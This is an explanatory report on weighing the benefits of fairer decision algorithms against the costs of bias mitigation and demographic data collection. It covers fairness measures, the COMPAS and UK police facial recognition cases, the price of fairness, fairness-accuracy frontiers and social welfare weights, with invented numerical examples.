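# Weighing the benefits of fairer algorithms against the costs of data collection and bias mitigation

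## The gains and costs being weighed

Public bodies and companies use algorithms to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, a medical test or a benefits investigation. Many of these systems make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. A fairness gap is the difference between groups in a stated outcome of an algorithm, such as the rate of wrongful flags. Bias mitigation means changing the data, the training or the decision rule to narrow that gap. Mitigation takes staff time and can lower accuracy, so a policy maker who learns that a model works worse for a small group has to decide whether to spend money on mitigation, on data about that group, on both, or on neither.

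British police forces search a national database of about 19 million custody photographs for faces that resemble an image of a suspect. Tests had shown that the software suggested more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that in 2024 police chiefs raised the confidence score a photograph had to reach before the system listed it as a possible match. This sharply reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced any possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. The government chose to buy a different algorithm, which was due for operational trials in early 2026, according to its *Summary* (2025) of the tests. In November 2026 police inspectors still found that the system was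 more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

### Measures of fairness and why they conflict

The size of a gap depends on what one counts. Suppose an agency uses a model to pick benefit claims for investigation, as Amsterdam tried to do for welfare, and later learns which claims contained an error. The counts below are invented.

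| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Claims assessed | 1,000 | 200 |
| Error in the claim, flagged | 120 | 72 |
| Error in the claim, missed | 80 | 8 |
| No error, flagged | 80 | 48 |
| No error, not flagged | 720 | 72 |
| Base rate (share of claims with an error) | 20% | 40% |
| Selection rate (share flagged) | 20% | 60% |
| False positive rate (share of correct claims flagged) | 10% | 40% |
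| False negative rate (share of errors missed) | 40% | 10% |
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that were right) | 84% | 72% |
| Share of flagged claims with an error | 60% | 60% |
| Share of unflagged claims with an error | 10% | 10% |

Equal selection rates, also known as statistical or demographic parity, would require the model to flag the same share of each group. American employment law has a rough version called the four-fifths rule. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes this rule as treating a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the table, 40 per cent of the smaller group escape investigation, half the larger group's rate of 80 per cent, so the model would fail. The measure doesn't account for whether the flags were right.

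Equal false positive rates concern only the people whose claims were correct. The model flags 80 of 800 such people in the larger group (10%) and 48 of 120 in the smaller one (40%). If false negative rates must match as well, researchers call the criterion error rate balance or equalised odds. Equal accuracy gives a missed error the same weight as a wrongful investigation, though few agencies would consider them equally harmful.

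A model is calibrated if a given score indicates the same chance of an error in a claim, whichever group the claimant belongs to. This model is perfectly calibrated, because in every group a flagged claim has a 60 per cent chance of containing an error and an unflagged claim has a 10 per cent chance. The agency could truthfully call the model fair, but a claimant from the smaller group could correctly object that it flags innocent people in their group four times as often as innocent people in the larger one.

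The same disagreement arose over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could hold at once, because four quantities are tied together:

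false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the base rate and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. The false positive rate is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.9, or 40 per cent, for the smaller group in the table and 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6, or 10 per cent, for the larger group. If the agency kept the PPV at 60 per cent and let the model miss 40 per cent of errors in both groups, the smaller group's false positive rate would still be 27 per cent. In the COMPAS data the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so some imbalance was unavoidable.

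Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, similarly proved that, for scores in general, calibration and balanced errors can both hold only when groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy more than one of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration.

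These theorems mostly concern exact equality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small differences and found many models that were roughly fair on several measures. But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. An agency may hardly notice the conflict if its groups' base rates differ by two points, but it has to choose between fairness measures if they differ by 20, as in the table.

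The choice of fairness measure should depend on how the decision affects people. De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics*, suggest looking at false positives when the algorithm imposes a burden, such as a refusal of bail, and at false negatives when it provides a benefit, such as a relevant job advertisement. For a clinical score that a doctor compares with one fixed threshold, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) prioritizes calibration over both.

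All of this assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate, which is risky because they may contain label bias, meaning error that differs between groups. If investigators have examined the smaller group more closely for years, part of its 40 per cent base rate is due to the extra scrutiny. A model can be perfectly calibrated to these records even though they are distorted.

### Where mitigation acts

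Engineers can intervene before, during or after training. The most common method before training is reweighting, which makes some past records count for more than others so that group and outcome are no longer correlated in the data. With the table's figures, a claim with an error from the smaller group would count as 0.58 of a record and a correct claim from that group as 1.28, and the weighted base rate of both groups would be 23 per cent. Equalising base rates is sensible if the original difference was an artefact, but questionable if it was real. It can also make a model look fairer than it is. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual measures then showed parity, but a disparity of about 10 per cent remained when the researchers checked against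 audit-study data.

During training, the engineer can have the model minimise prediction error subject to a constraint, for instance that selection rates may differ between groups by no more than five percentage points. Alternatively, the engineer can add a penalty, so that the model minimises error plus λ times the gap. A larger λ gives a smaller gap but more error. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a constraint guarantees the limit, whereas a penalty is generally easier to handle with standard training methods.

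Adjustment after training changes how scores become decisions without changing the model. The British police did this when they raised a single threshold for everyone. An agency can also set a separate threshold for each group, which can equalise error rates, but it must then know the group of every person it assesses, and treating people differently by group may be unlawful. Equal error rates also do not guarantee that anyone is better off, because the agency could achieve them by flagging more innocent people in the larger group, which is known as levelling down.

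Whether better data collection or a change to the algorithm is worth the money depends on why the gap between groups exists. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect better collection to help most where the data contain too few people from a group. They recommend changing the algorithm where the same information means different things in different groups. For example, a question about a "red rash" is informative only for some skin colours. Neither remedy helps much when the recorded outcome is wrong. One American healthcare algorithm used patients' predicted costs to estimate their needs, and it underestimated the needs of Black patients because less was spent on their care at the same level of need. Fairness constraints mostly depend on the recorded outcome being the true one, so in such cases the money should go towards finding a better outcome to predict.

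### More records, or labels on the records

"Better data" can refer to two quite different kinds of data. Representative data include enough accurate records from each group for the model to work for that group. Demographic data show who belongs to which group.

Simple random sampling does not guarantee enough data on small groups. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 60 in which pregnant people make up 5 per cent. Even a perfectly representative sample gives the model few pregnant patients to learn from, so the collector has to include more of them than their share of the population.

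Demographic data reveal gaps between groups, though they do not by themselves make a model more accurate. Without the group column, the agency in the table would see 1,200 claims, an accuracy of 82 per cent and a false positive rate of 14 per cent, and would have no reason to suspect that the false positive rate was 40 per cent among some claimants. Most mitigation methods also need these labels, but Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) point out in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that the labels are largely unavailable in practice. CDEI, a British government centre for data ethics, reports in *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* that many service providers struggle to get them.

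One obstacle, the legal limits on using sensitive personal data, has become smaller in Europe. Article 4a of the EU AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data, as an exception, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. Providers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

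An agency may need to buy demographic labels, more records from a minority group, or both. It may hold 50,000 records from a minority without knowing it, or have a carefully completed ethnicity field and only 200 people in the category that matters. A budget line labelled only "data" doesn't show which problem the money will solve.

### Who gains and who pays

*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's manual for judging public spending, tells officials to consider who receives each benefit and who bears each cost, including those outside their own organisation. The main benefits and costs of fairness work are as follows.

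| Gain or cost | Who receives or bears it | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain: fewer errors | People the model misjudged; staff who chased false leads | Errors avoided |
| Gain: better access | People wrongly refused a loan, test or benefit | Extra correct approvals |
| Gain: fewer wrongful sanctions | People wrongly penalised, and their households | Weeks of lost income, days detained |
| Gain: trust | The organisation and the public it serves | Surveys, complaints |
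| Gain: legal risk avoided | The organisation, and its taxpayers or owners | Chance of a case times its cost |
| Cost: staff and computing | The organisation or its supplier | Money |
| Cost: recruiting people to supply data | The organisation; participants, in time | Money and hours |
| Cost: labelling records | The organisation or its supplier | Money per record |
| Cost: lost performance | Anyone who relied on the correct decisions | Correct decisions lost |
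| Cost: privacy | People whose group membership goes on file | Often only in words |
| Cost: delay | People still subject to the old model | Months times errors per month |

An organisation pays most of the costs of making its algorithms fairer, but most of the benefits go to people outside it. An agency that looks only at its own budget will therefore tend to spend too little on mitigation. Legal risk and the possible loss of public trust give it a reason to spend more, because it bears those losses itself. When the facial recognition results came out, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed not to have heard of the bias earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

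Collecting demographic data raises privacy concerns. Data Values Digest's *How to build data justice into AI systems* warns that it can extend surveillance and misrepresent people's identities, and that these harms usually fall on the communities most exposed to algorithmic discrimination. The people mitigation is meant to help may therefore also be harmed by the data collection. Mitigation can also be slow. The Home Office commissioned tests of the police system in winter 2023, and two years later the replacement had not begun operational trials.

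Economists have two main ways of weighing these gains and costs. Cost-benefit analysis expresses all the gains and losses of each option in one unit, usually money, and compares the totals. Cost-effectiveness analysis puts a price only on the costs and divides them by a result, such as the number of wrongful investigations avoided. If retraining costs £18,000 and prevents 12 wrongful investigations, while new data cost £72,000 and prevent 36, retraining costs £1,500 per case and new data cost £2,000. This comparison does not show whether either option is worth the money. To help judge that, *The Green Book 2026* suggests a switching value, which is the value of an uncertain quantity at which the best option changes. The new data would pay for themselves if avoiding one wrongful investigation were worth at least £2,000, and officials can then debate whether that value is plausible.

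Distributional weights multiply a gain or loss by a number that depends on who receives it, usually so that a pound counts for more in a poor household than in a rich one. They matter a good deal for social security payments, which *The Green Book 2026* treats as transfers, a cost to the payer and an equal gain to the recipient. When an agency wrongly stops a payment of £500, the claimant's loss and the agency's saving cancel out in an unweighted total, leaving only the knock-on harm, such as debt or an appeal. With weights, the claimant's £500 loss counts for more than the taxpayer's £500 gain.

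### From percentage points to people

None of these methods can use a percentage-point gap as input. The 30-point gap in false positive rates in the table applies only to the 120 people in the smaller group whose claims were correct. Lowering their rate to match the larger group's would reduce wrongful flags among them from 48 to 12, sparing 36 people an investigation. The larger group has a lower rate but more wrongful flags, at 80. A general improvement that halved both rates would spare 64 people, but the smaller group's rate would still be four times as high. Which result is better depends on how much weight the policy maker gives to the worse-off group.

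Chouldechova shows that when a flag brings a harsher penalty, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the gap in their flag rates times the difference between the harsh penalty and the mild one. If a flag stops payments for eight weeks and the gap is 30 points, each correct claimant in the smaller group loses on average 2.4 more weeks of income than a correct claimant in the larger group, or 288 weeks in total for the smaller group's 120 correct claimants. If a flag means that a clerk rereads the file for ten minutes, the same gap does almost no harm.

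Lost performance should also be expressed as a count. If the agency has only the flags to go on and randomly withdraws three-quarters of those in the smaller group, it spares the 36 people but also lets through 54 claims with real errors. With a finer score, it would miss fewer of these claims because staff could drop the weakest flags first. In either case, the policy maker can compare the number of people spared with the number of errors missed.

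The police decision lacked a figure for one side of the comparison. At the 25,000 searches a month given in the official summary, a fall from 56 to 14 per cent means about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match, though that figure mixes correct matches with mistaken ones. On the other side, Wilding and Boffey report that at certain settings the system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. Converting that ratio into a number of people requires the underlying rates and the number of searches. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but it was unknown how many people the police had questioned after a wrong match.

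## Theoretical models of performance lost to fairness

The price of fairness is the best performance an organisation can achieve without a fairness requirement, minus the best it can achieve with one. Some researchers divide this difference by the first figure to get a percentage.

In this invented example, a support programme has 100 places and 500 applicants, 300 from group A and 200 from group B. A model predicts each applicant's chance of being in need.

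| Predicted chance of need | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.44 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 230 | 160 |

A programme that aims only to reach as many people in need as possible admits people in order of their chance of being in need. It admits 70 people from A and 30 from B, and it can expect 66 of the 100 to be in need. Equal selection rates would give 60 places to A and 40 to B. Ten places would therefore move from the last admitted members of A, who each have a 0.50 chance of being in need, to the first excluded members of B, who each have a 0.44 chance. This would reduce the expected number of correct placements by 0.6, or 0.9 per cent of the original 66.

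### From sharing resources to setting bail

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis coined the term "price of fairness" in 2011 for problems such as allocating donor kidneys, where the allocation that saves the most years of life may leave some groups of patients with very little. They studied two fairness rules. Max-min fairness measures what each participant gets as a fraction of the most that participant could have had, then makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Proportional fairness picks the allocation where, after any change, the participants' percentage losses would add up to at least as much as their percentage gains.

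The 2011 work set upper limits on the benefit lost to fairness. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, lowered one of these limits. They showed that when two participants could each gain equally much, proportional fairness reduces total benefit by at most 6.7 per cent, rather than 8.6 per cent. The limit rises with the number of participants and with the inequality in what each could gain. According to *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026), the worst-case loss can approach the entire benefit as the number of participants grows. A limit that high does little to help an agency estimate the loss from its own fairness requirement.

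Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, applied the idea to American bail decisions and estimated an actual price. They scored each decision rule as follows:

utility = share of defendants detained who would have committed a violent crime − c × share of defendants detained

Both shares are fractions of all defendants, and c is the harm of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule detains everyone whose risk of violent crime is at least c. If detention rates or false positive rates must be equal across groups, the best rule sets a different threshold for each group. The two rules nearly always differ, so the requirement nearly always lowers the net benefit that the best rule can achieve.

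The researchers used COMPAS data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their own risk model and a detention rate fixed at 30 per cent.

| Requirement | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

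The court would detain 300 of every 1,000 defendants. Under equal detention rates, 51 of those detained would be low-risk people held in place of higher-risk ones. But the single threshold detained Black defendants at more than twice the rate of white defendants (40 per cent against 18 per cent). The disparity was similar among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime (32 per cent against 14 per cent).

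These percentages became a standard illustration of the trade-off, although they describe one county, one model and one detention rate. The later discussion of experiments covers a 2026 reanalysis of the COMPAS data.

### The fairness-accuracy frontier

The Florida estimates are for exact equality. A policy maker who would accept narrowing the gap without closing it needs to see the options in between, which make up the fairness-accuracy frontier. At any point on the frontier, no available algorithm could improve fairness without losing performance, or the reverse.

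In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved that for yes-or-no decisions, every point on this frontier comes from applying one threshold per group to people's predicted chances. The frontier's position depends on the population, the value placed on each outcome and the fairness measure, not on whether engineers intervene before, during or after training. So if a supplier reports that mitigation lowered accuracy by three points, the supplier may have used a poor method. An agency whose current model falls short of the frontier can improve fairness and performance at the same time.

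To locate the frontier, an agency needs good estimates of how predicted chances of success are distributed within each group, which is easier than predicting well for each individual. The result may also matter to courts, because American discrimination cases can depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. But the frontier includes some rules that few agencies would want to defend. Under certain fairness measures, the best rule for a group accepts people with low chances of success ahead of people with high ones.

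The steepness of the trade-off depends on the information the algorithm has about each group. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, measure accuracy by each group's error rate and fairness by the gap between the two rates. They call inputs group-balanced if each group has the lower error rate under the algorithm that is best for that group. Inputs are group-skewed if one group has the lower error rate even under the algorithm that is best for the other. Skew can arise when, for example, hospitals record medical data more accurately for rich patients than for poor ones.

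With balanced inputs, the only trade-off is between one group's errors and the other's, and fairness is never a reason to make both groups worse off. With skewed inputs, some algorithms on the frontier narrow the gap between the groups' errors by raising both.

Liang and colleagues give an example with a score that is either high or low. Following the score produces errors for 25 per cent of one group, Red, and 33 per cent of the other, Blue. If the score is the algorithm's only input, the designer can narrow the gap only by ignoring the score some of the time. Replacing it with a coin toss for half the people halves the gap but raises the error rates to 37.5 and 42 per cent. The rates become equal only when the algorithm doesn't use the score at all and is wrong about half of each group.

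If the algorithm can see who belongs to which group, the designer can follow the score for Blue and add errors for Red alone until both groups have an error rate of 33 per cent. Demographic data thus greatly reduce the accuracy lost to equality: Red's error rate rises by 8 points instead of 25, and Blue's no longer rises at all. Yet nobody is better off than before equality was required. This is levelling down, and in this example the only real remedy is a new input that gives more information about Blue. Liang and colleagues point out that if new inputs turn a skewed set of inputs into a balanced one, there is no longer any case for worsening both groups. Their model assumes that the designer already knows how the inputs relate to outcomes in each group, so the finding supports paying for a better test or question but does not show what more records of the existing kind would be worth.

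Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31 per cent of participants preferred levelling down, meaning an allocation that was more equal but worse for everyone.

A regulator often cannot choose the algorithm and can only decide what information it may use. For this case, *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) restates the result that banning the use of group membership is bad for every policy maker, whatever weight they give to fairness, if and only if the remaining inputs are strictly group-balanced. If the inputs are skewed, some policy makers could reasonably support a ban.

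### The price depends on how many places exist

*Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) argues that most estimates of the performance lost to fairness mix two effects. A fairness requirement often changes how many people an algorithm selects as well as which people, and part of the measured loss comes from the change in number. If the number selected is held fixed, the loss equals the number of places reassigned multiplied by the average loss per reassignment.

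In the invented programme, the price of equal selection rates changes with capacity as follows.

| Places | Best allocation (A / B) | Equal rates (A / B) | Expected correct placements lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 / 20 | 30 / 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 70 / 30 | 60 / 40 | 0.6 |
| 110 | 70 / 40 | 66 / 44 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 120 / 80 | 120 / 80 | 0 |

With 50 places, the programme admits only the clearest cases, which are equally common in both groups. With 200, it reaches everyone with a substantial chance of need, and the remaining places go to people whose chance is 0.05 whichever group they belong to. Requiring equal rates reduces performance between these two sizes. Ten extra places triple the loss there, because equal rates then require the programme to pass over four people from A with a 0.50 chance of need for four from B with a 0.05 chance.

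Goethals and colleagues found similar variation in six real datasets. Averaged over all capacities, requiring equal selection rates lowered the share of correct selections by 0.1 to 6.9 percentage points, while requiring equal false negative rates lowered it by at most 1.4 points. The loss was largest at a low capacity in four datasets, a medium capacity in one and a high capacity in one. An agency therefore can't rely on an estimate from a programme of a different size, and it should recalculate its own loss when its budget changes.

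They also altered one dataset to see what affects how much performance is lost to fairness. The loss was smaller when the groups' base rates were closer together and when the disadvantaged group was smaller, since fewer places then had to move between groups. Adding random errors to the disadvantaged group's data increased the loss, especially for equal false negative rates, which is an argument for better data on that group. But adding random errors to everyone's data reduced the loss. A model that predicts need very poorly has little performance to lose, so a small loss may only mean that the model is bad.

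When the number of places is fixed, helping one group means taking places from another. Goethals and colleagues use "levelling down" only for leaving places unused, so they don't count this as an example. They note that it's often politically easier to add places and direct them to the disadvantaged group. Ten additional places for B, funded by a larger budget rather than taken from A, would bring B's selection rate to 20 per cent, against 23 per cent for A, and would reach 4.4 more people in need.

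### Label bias can create or hide a price

Like the fairness measures, these calculations assume that the recorded outcomes are true. Suppose the programme's records miss 15 per cent of the need in group B, perhaps because its members see doctors less often, and miss none in group A. A recorded chance of 0.44 in group B then corresponds to a true chance of 0.44/0.85, or about 0.518. Moving the ten places from A to B therefore gains about 0.18 correct placements, instead of losing 0.6 as calculated from the records.

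The true price of fairness here is zero. Equal selection rates would be the best allocation even for a programme that cared only about reaching people in need, and the programme was losing the 0.18 by trusting its records. The switching value is 12 per cent, meaning that the move to equal rates is an improvement if the records miss more than 12 per cent of B's need. An agency could check this by thoroughly examining a sample of B's applicants, which may cost much less than a new model.

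Label bias can also make the loss from fairness look too small. If the records missed 15 per cent of need in both groups, the true loss would be 0.7 placements, slightly more than the measured 0.6. If they missed need only in group A, the measured loss would be even further below the true one. The agency has to find out which group's outcomes the records distort, and by how much.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues raise this problem about their own estimates. Their data record arrests, and heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods can lead to more arrests of Black people for the same conduct. In that case, the model underestimates the risk posed by white defendants, and some of the 9 per cent increase in crime is an artefact. They consider the problem smaller for violent crime, because the racial make-up of people arrested for it is in line with victims' reports.

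Researchers disagree about how much of the trade-off between fairness and performance is real. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, cite work that attributes it to actual differences between groups and other work that attributes it to biased labels. They also propose that it arises because researchers measure it on a fixed dataset, even though decisions change the people they affect.

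### Costs that appear after the decision

Valdrighi and colleagues use the example of lending, where an applicant with a higher credit score is more likely to repay. A repaid loan raises the score, a default lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged or lowers it. When the applicant applies again, the lender applies the same rule to the new score.

The lender chooses among policies that are all on the frontier for today's applicants but give different weights to fairness. The paper asks when a fairer policy would turn out at least as good as a less fair one for both the lender and fairness, and better for one of them, after each policy has changed its own applicants. The argument goes in three steps:

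1. Giving more weight to fairness lowers the score that the disadvantaged group needs. The newly accepted applicants are just below the lender's break-even point, so lending to them costs very little at first.
2. Those who repay come back with higher scores and are now profitable. Those who default come back with lower ones. The lender gains if, on average, accepting an applicant at the break-even point leaves that person less costly to the lender than a refusal would have.
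3. The old policy would have refused these applicants both times. Under the new one, people who repay are accepted again, and people who default may be refused, as they would have been anyway. The fairness gain therefore survives.

In one of the paper's settings, a default costs the lender five times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender breaks even on applicants with an 83 per cent chance of repaying. If repaying one loan raises this chance to 88 per cent, lending to a break-even applicant earns nothing on average from the first loan but about 0.23 of a repaid loan's profit from the second, while refusing the applicant earns nothing either time.

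The result also depends on the fairness measure. One option, called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, is to judge a policy by the outcome of the worst-off group. Under this measure, giving fairness more weight never lowers any group's acceptance rate, and the condition in step 2 is enough if every refusal counts as a harm to the applicant. If the measure is the gap between groups, the lender can also narrow it by refusing more people from the advantaged group. The gain from the disadvantaged group must then exceed the loss from the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged group must not end up ahead.

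The researchers simulated both cases with American credit scores for white and Black borrowers, who made up 88 and 12 per cent of the data. When they measured fairness by the gap, the lender did best by giving fairness no weight, because it lost more by refusing good white applicants than it gained from new Black applicants. With the Rawlsian measure, small fairness weights were always a mistake. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 150 points and a repayment raised it by 75, the lender did better later on under a policy that cut the score required of Black applicants from about 655 to 580 and left the requirement for white applicants unchanged.

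This simulation uses real scores, but the effects of the loans are assumed. The most important assumption is that when repayment raises a person's score, it also raises their actual chance of repaying the next loan. For a lender that counts only the profits and losses on loans it makes, any rise in that chance, however small, satisfies the condition in step 2. Evidence on whether the rise occurs would therefore be more useful than further mathematics.

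The comparison also covers only the later round. An applicant with an 80 per cent chance of repaying costs the lender 0.2 of a loan's profit in the first round. If repaying raised that chance to 85 per cent, the lender would recover just 0.08 in the next round. The lender can recover the cost of relaxing the threshold slightly but may not recover the cost of relaxing it a lot, so a cost-benefit analysis should add up both rounds.

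Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a decision-maker can gain because the people it decides about have become less qualified. In one simulation, credit scores could only fall, dropping 150 points after a default. As the lender accepted more Black applicants, more of them defaulted, and their average chance of repaying declined. The lender's accuracy improved because refusing these people was now the correct decision. When the researchers counted only the profits and losses on loans made, the improvement disappeared. Better accuracy after a fairness reform is therefore incomplete evidence without information on what happened to the applicants' own finances.

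### What the price leaves out

The price of fairness measures the decision-maker's loss but leaves out the gain to the people affected. Wilms and Heitz assign a value to each outcome for those people, so that a treatment can help a sick patient but harm a healthy one through its side effects. Valdrighi and colleagues do something similar with the costs of refusal. But both use these values only to measure how fair a policy is, and neither adds them to the decision-maker's gains and losses. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that detention has the same cost for everyone, though they acknowledge that detaining a child's sole carer arguably does more harm.

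The models also treat each person's group and predicted chance as known. Collecting the data and verifying that the fairness requirement is met are extra expenses.

The loss of 0.6 correct placements in the invented programme is calculated by valuing a correct placement equally in both groups. If the records are accurate, moving the ten places is worthwhile once a correct placement in B is worth at least 1.14 times one in A (0.50/0.44). That could well be true if people in B have less money or fewer other sources of help. Economists use social welfare functions to make such judgements explicit.

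## Social welfare models and weights for disadvantaged groups

A social welfare function combines everyone's well-being into one score. It lets a policy maker rank algorithms by how well off they leave people instead of by how equal their error rates are. The analyst estimates each person's well-being under each algorithm, puts the estimates into a formula and picks the algorithm with the highest score. The simplest formula is a weighted sum:

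W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u is a person's well-being, which economists call utility, and w is the weight society gives it. Equal weights produce the utilitarian rule, which maximises total well-being. Putting all the weight on the worst-off person produces the Rawlsian rule. Alpha fairness covers these two rules and everything in between:

W = sum of u^(1 − α)/(1 − α), or the sum of log u when α = 1

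A higher α gives more weight to the worse off. A small gain to a person with well-being u counts in proportion to u^(−α), so the same gain counts 2^α times as much for someone half as well off.

| α | What the best option maximises | Value of a small gain to someone half as well off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Total well-being | 1 |
| 1 | The sum of the logarithms, which is proportional fairness | 2 |
| 3 | A score dominated by the worse off | 8 |
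| Very large | The well-being of the worst-off person | Almost unlimited |

In the invented support programme, moving ten places from group A to group B was worthwhile if a correct placement in B was worth at least 1.14 times as much as one in A. Suppose members of B are 80 per cent as well off as members of A, and a place is a small gain for either. A correct placement in B is then worth 1.25^α times as much as one in A, and this ratio reaches 1.14 when α is about 0.57. A policy maker would therefore move the places if their α were 1, but not if it were 0.5.

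One way to choose α is to imagine being one of the people affected without knowing which, a thought experiment philosophers call the veil of ignorance. Someone who dislikes risk will worry about ending up among the worst off, and α measures how much. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, note that four conditions are enough to produce this family of functions. The score must rise if everyone is better off, and it must ignore who people are. The ranking of outcomes must not depend on people whose well-being stays the same, and it must not change when everyone's well-being is rescaled. Since the score ignores who people are, alpha fairness favours a disadvantaged group only because its members are worse off.

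### Smaller gaps that leave people worse off

Heidari and colleagues compare a model that gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8 with one that gives them 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.30. Judged on equality alone, the first is better, but four of the five people do better under the second and the other loses only 0.02. Alpha fairness scores the second model higher unless α is above about 65. At any finite α, levelling down lowers the score because it imposes a loss that benefits nobody.

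Improving welfare can also make error rates more equal. Heidari and colleagues trained models to predict as accurately as possible while reaching a minimum welfare score. Raising the minimum reduced accuracy but consistently narrowed the gaps in error rates between groups.

The reverse is less reliable, because narrowing a gap may not raise anyone's welfare. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) studied a standard type of model that draws a boundary between people it approves and people it refuses. The model minimised prediction error while keeping the gap between two groups below a limit. They measured each group's welfare by how many of its members were approved, and proved that whenever the limit affected the model's decisions, some way of tightening it helped neither group. In some cases, tightening it left both groups with fewer approvals.

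This can happen because the limit applies only to the difference between groups. If a lender's approval rate for qualified applicants fell from 60 to 50 per cent in one group and from 40 to 36 per cent in the other, the gap would narrow from 20 points to 14 even though both groups lost loans. A lender faces this risk because it can approve fewer people, but an agency that fills a fixed number of places does not.

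In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues argue that common fairness constraints often harm the groups they are meant to help. Their main example is diabetes screening, which takes patients' time and money but is usually worthwhile for those whose risk is above 1.5 per cent. Using survey data on 18,000 American adults, they estimated risk from age, body mass index and ethnicity, then applied three fairness constraints.

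| Rule | Threshold for screening | Who is worse off than with accurate scores and one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Leave ethnicity out of the model | 1.5% for everyone, on less accurate scores | Nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a worthwhile test; about 9% of white patients have one that isn't worthwhile |
| Equal screening rates | About 1% for white patients, 2.5% for Asian patients | White patients just below 1.5% risk; Asian patients just above it |
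| Equal false negative rates | 0.9% for white patients, 2.5% for Asian patients | The same two sets of patients |

No value of α would justify these constraints. In this example, testing one patient doesn't prevent another from being tested, so the best policy is to screen each patient who can expect to benefit. This result assumes that 1.5 per cent is the right threshold for everyone. But if early diagnosis helped Asian patients more than others, their threshold should be below 1.5 per cent, even further from the 2.5 per cent that equal rates would require.

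Weights matter when resources are scarce. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also simulated spending $10,000 on rides to court in a city where 5,000 white and 5,000 Black residents have court dates. Americans who miss a court date can be arrested and jailed. Black residents live further from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. The most efficient allocation raises appearances by 730 and gives Black residents about 30 per cent of the rides. Giving them half the rides raises appearances by 710. A welfare function can help a policy maker decide whether the more even distribution is worth 20 fewer appearances.

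### When welfare supports equal rates

Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, asked whether a person behind the veil of ignorance would adopt a parity constraint as a general rule. They used a welfare function for groups:

W = sum of p × φ(U)

For each group, p is its share of the population and U is its average well-being. The function φ rises more slowly as well-being increases, so a gain counts for more in a worse-off group.

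Suppose that 80 per cent of one group need a treatment, 20 per cent of another group of equal size do, and a doctor knows only which group each patient belongs to. A patient's well-being is 1 if the doctor makes the right decision and 0 otherwise. Treating everyone in the first group and nobody in the second gives both groups an average of 0.8. Equalised odds rules this out, because when the doctor knows only a patient's group, it requires the same chance of treatment for both groups. The doctor could instead treat everyone, which gives averages of 0.8 and 0.2, or toss a coin for each patient, which gives 0.5 and 0.5. Treating only the first group therefore violates equalised odds, but it leaves the two groups equally well off and makes both better off than the coin toss does.

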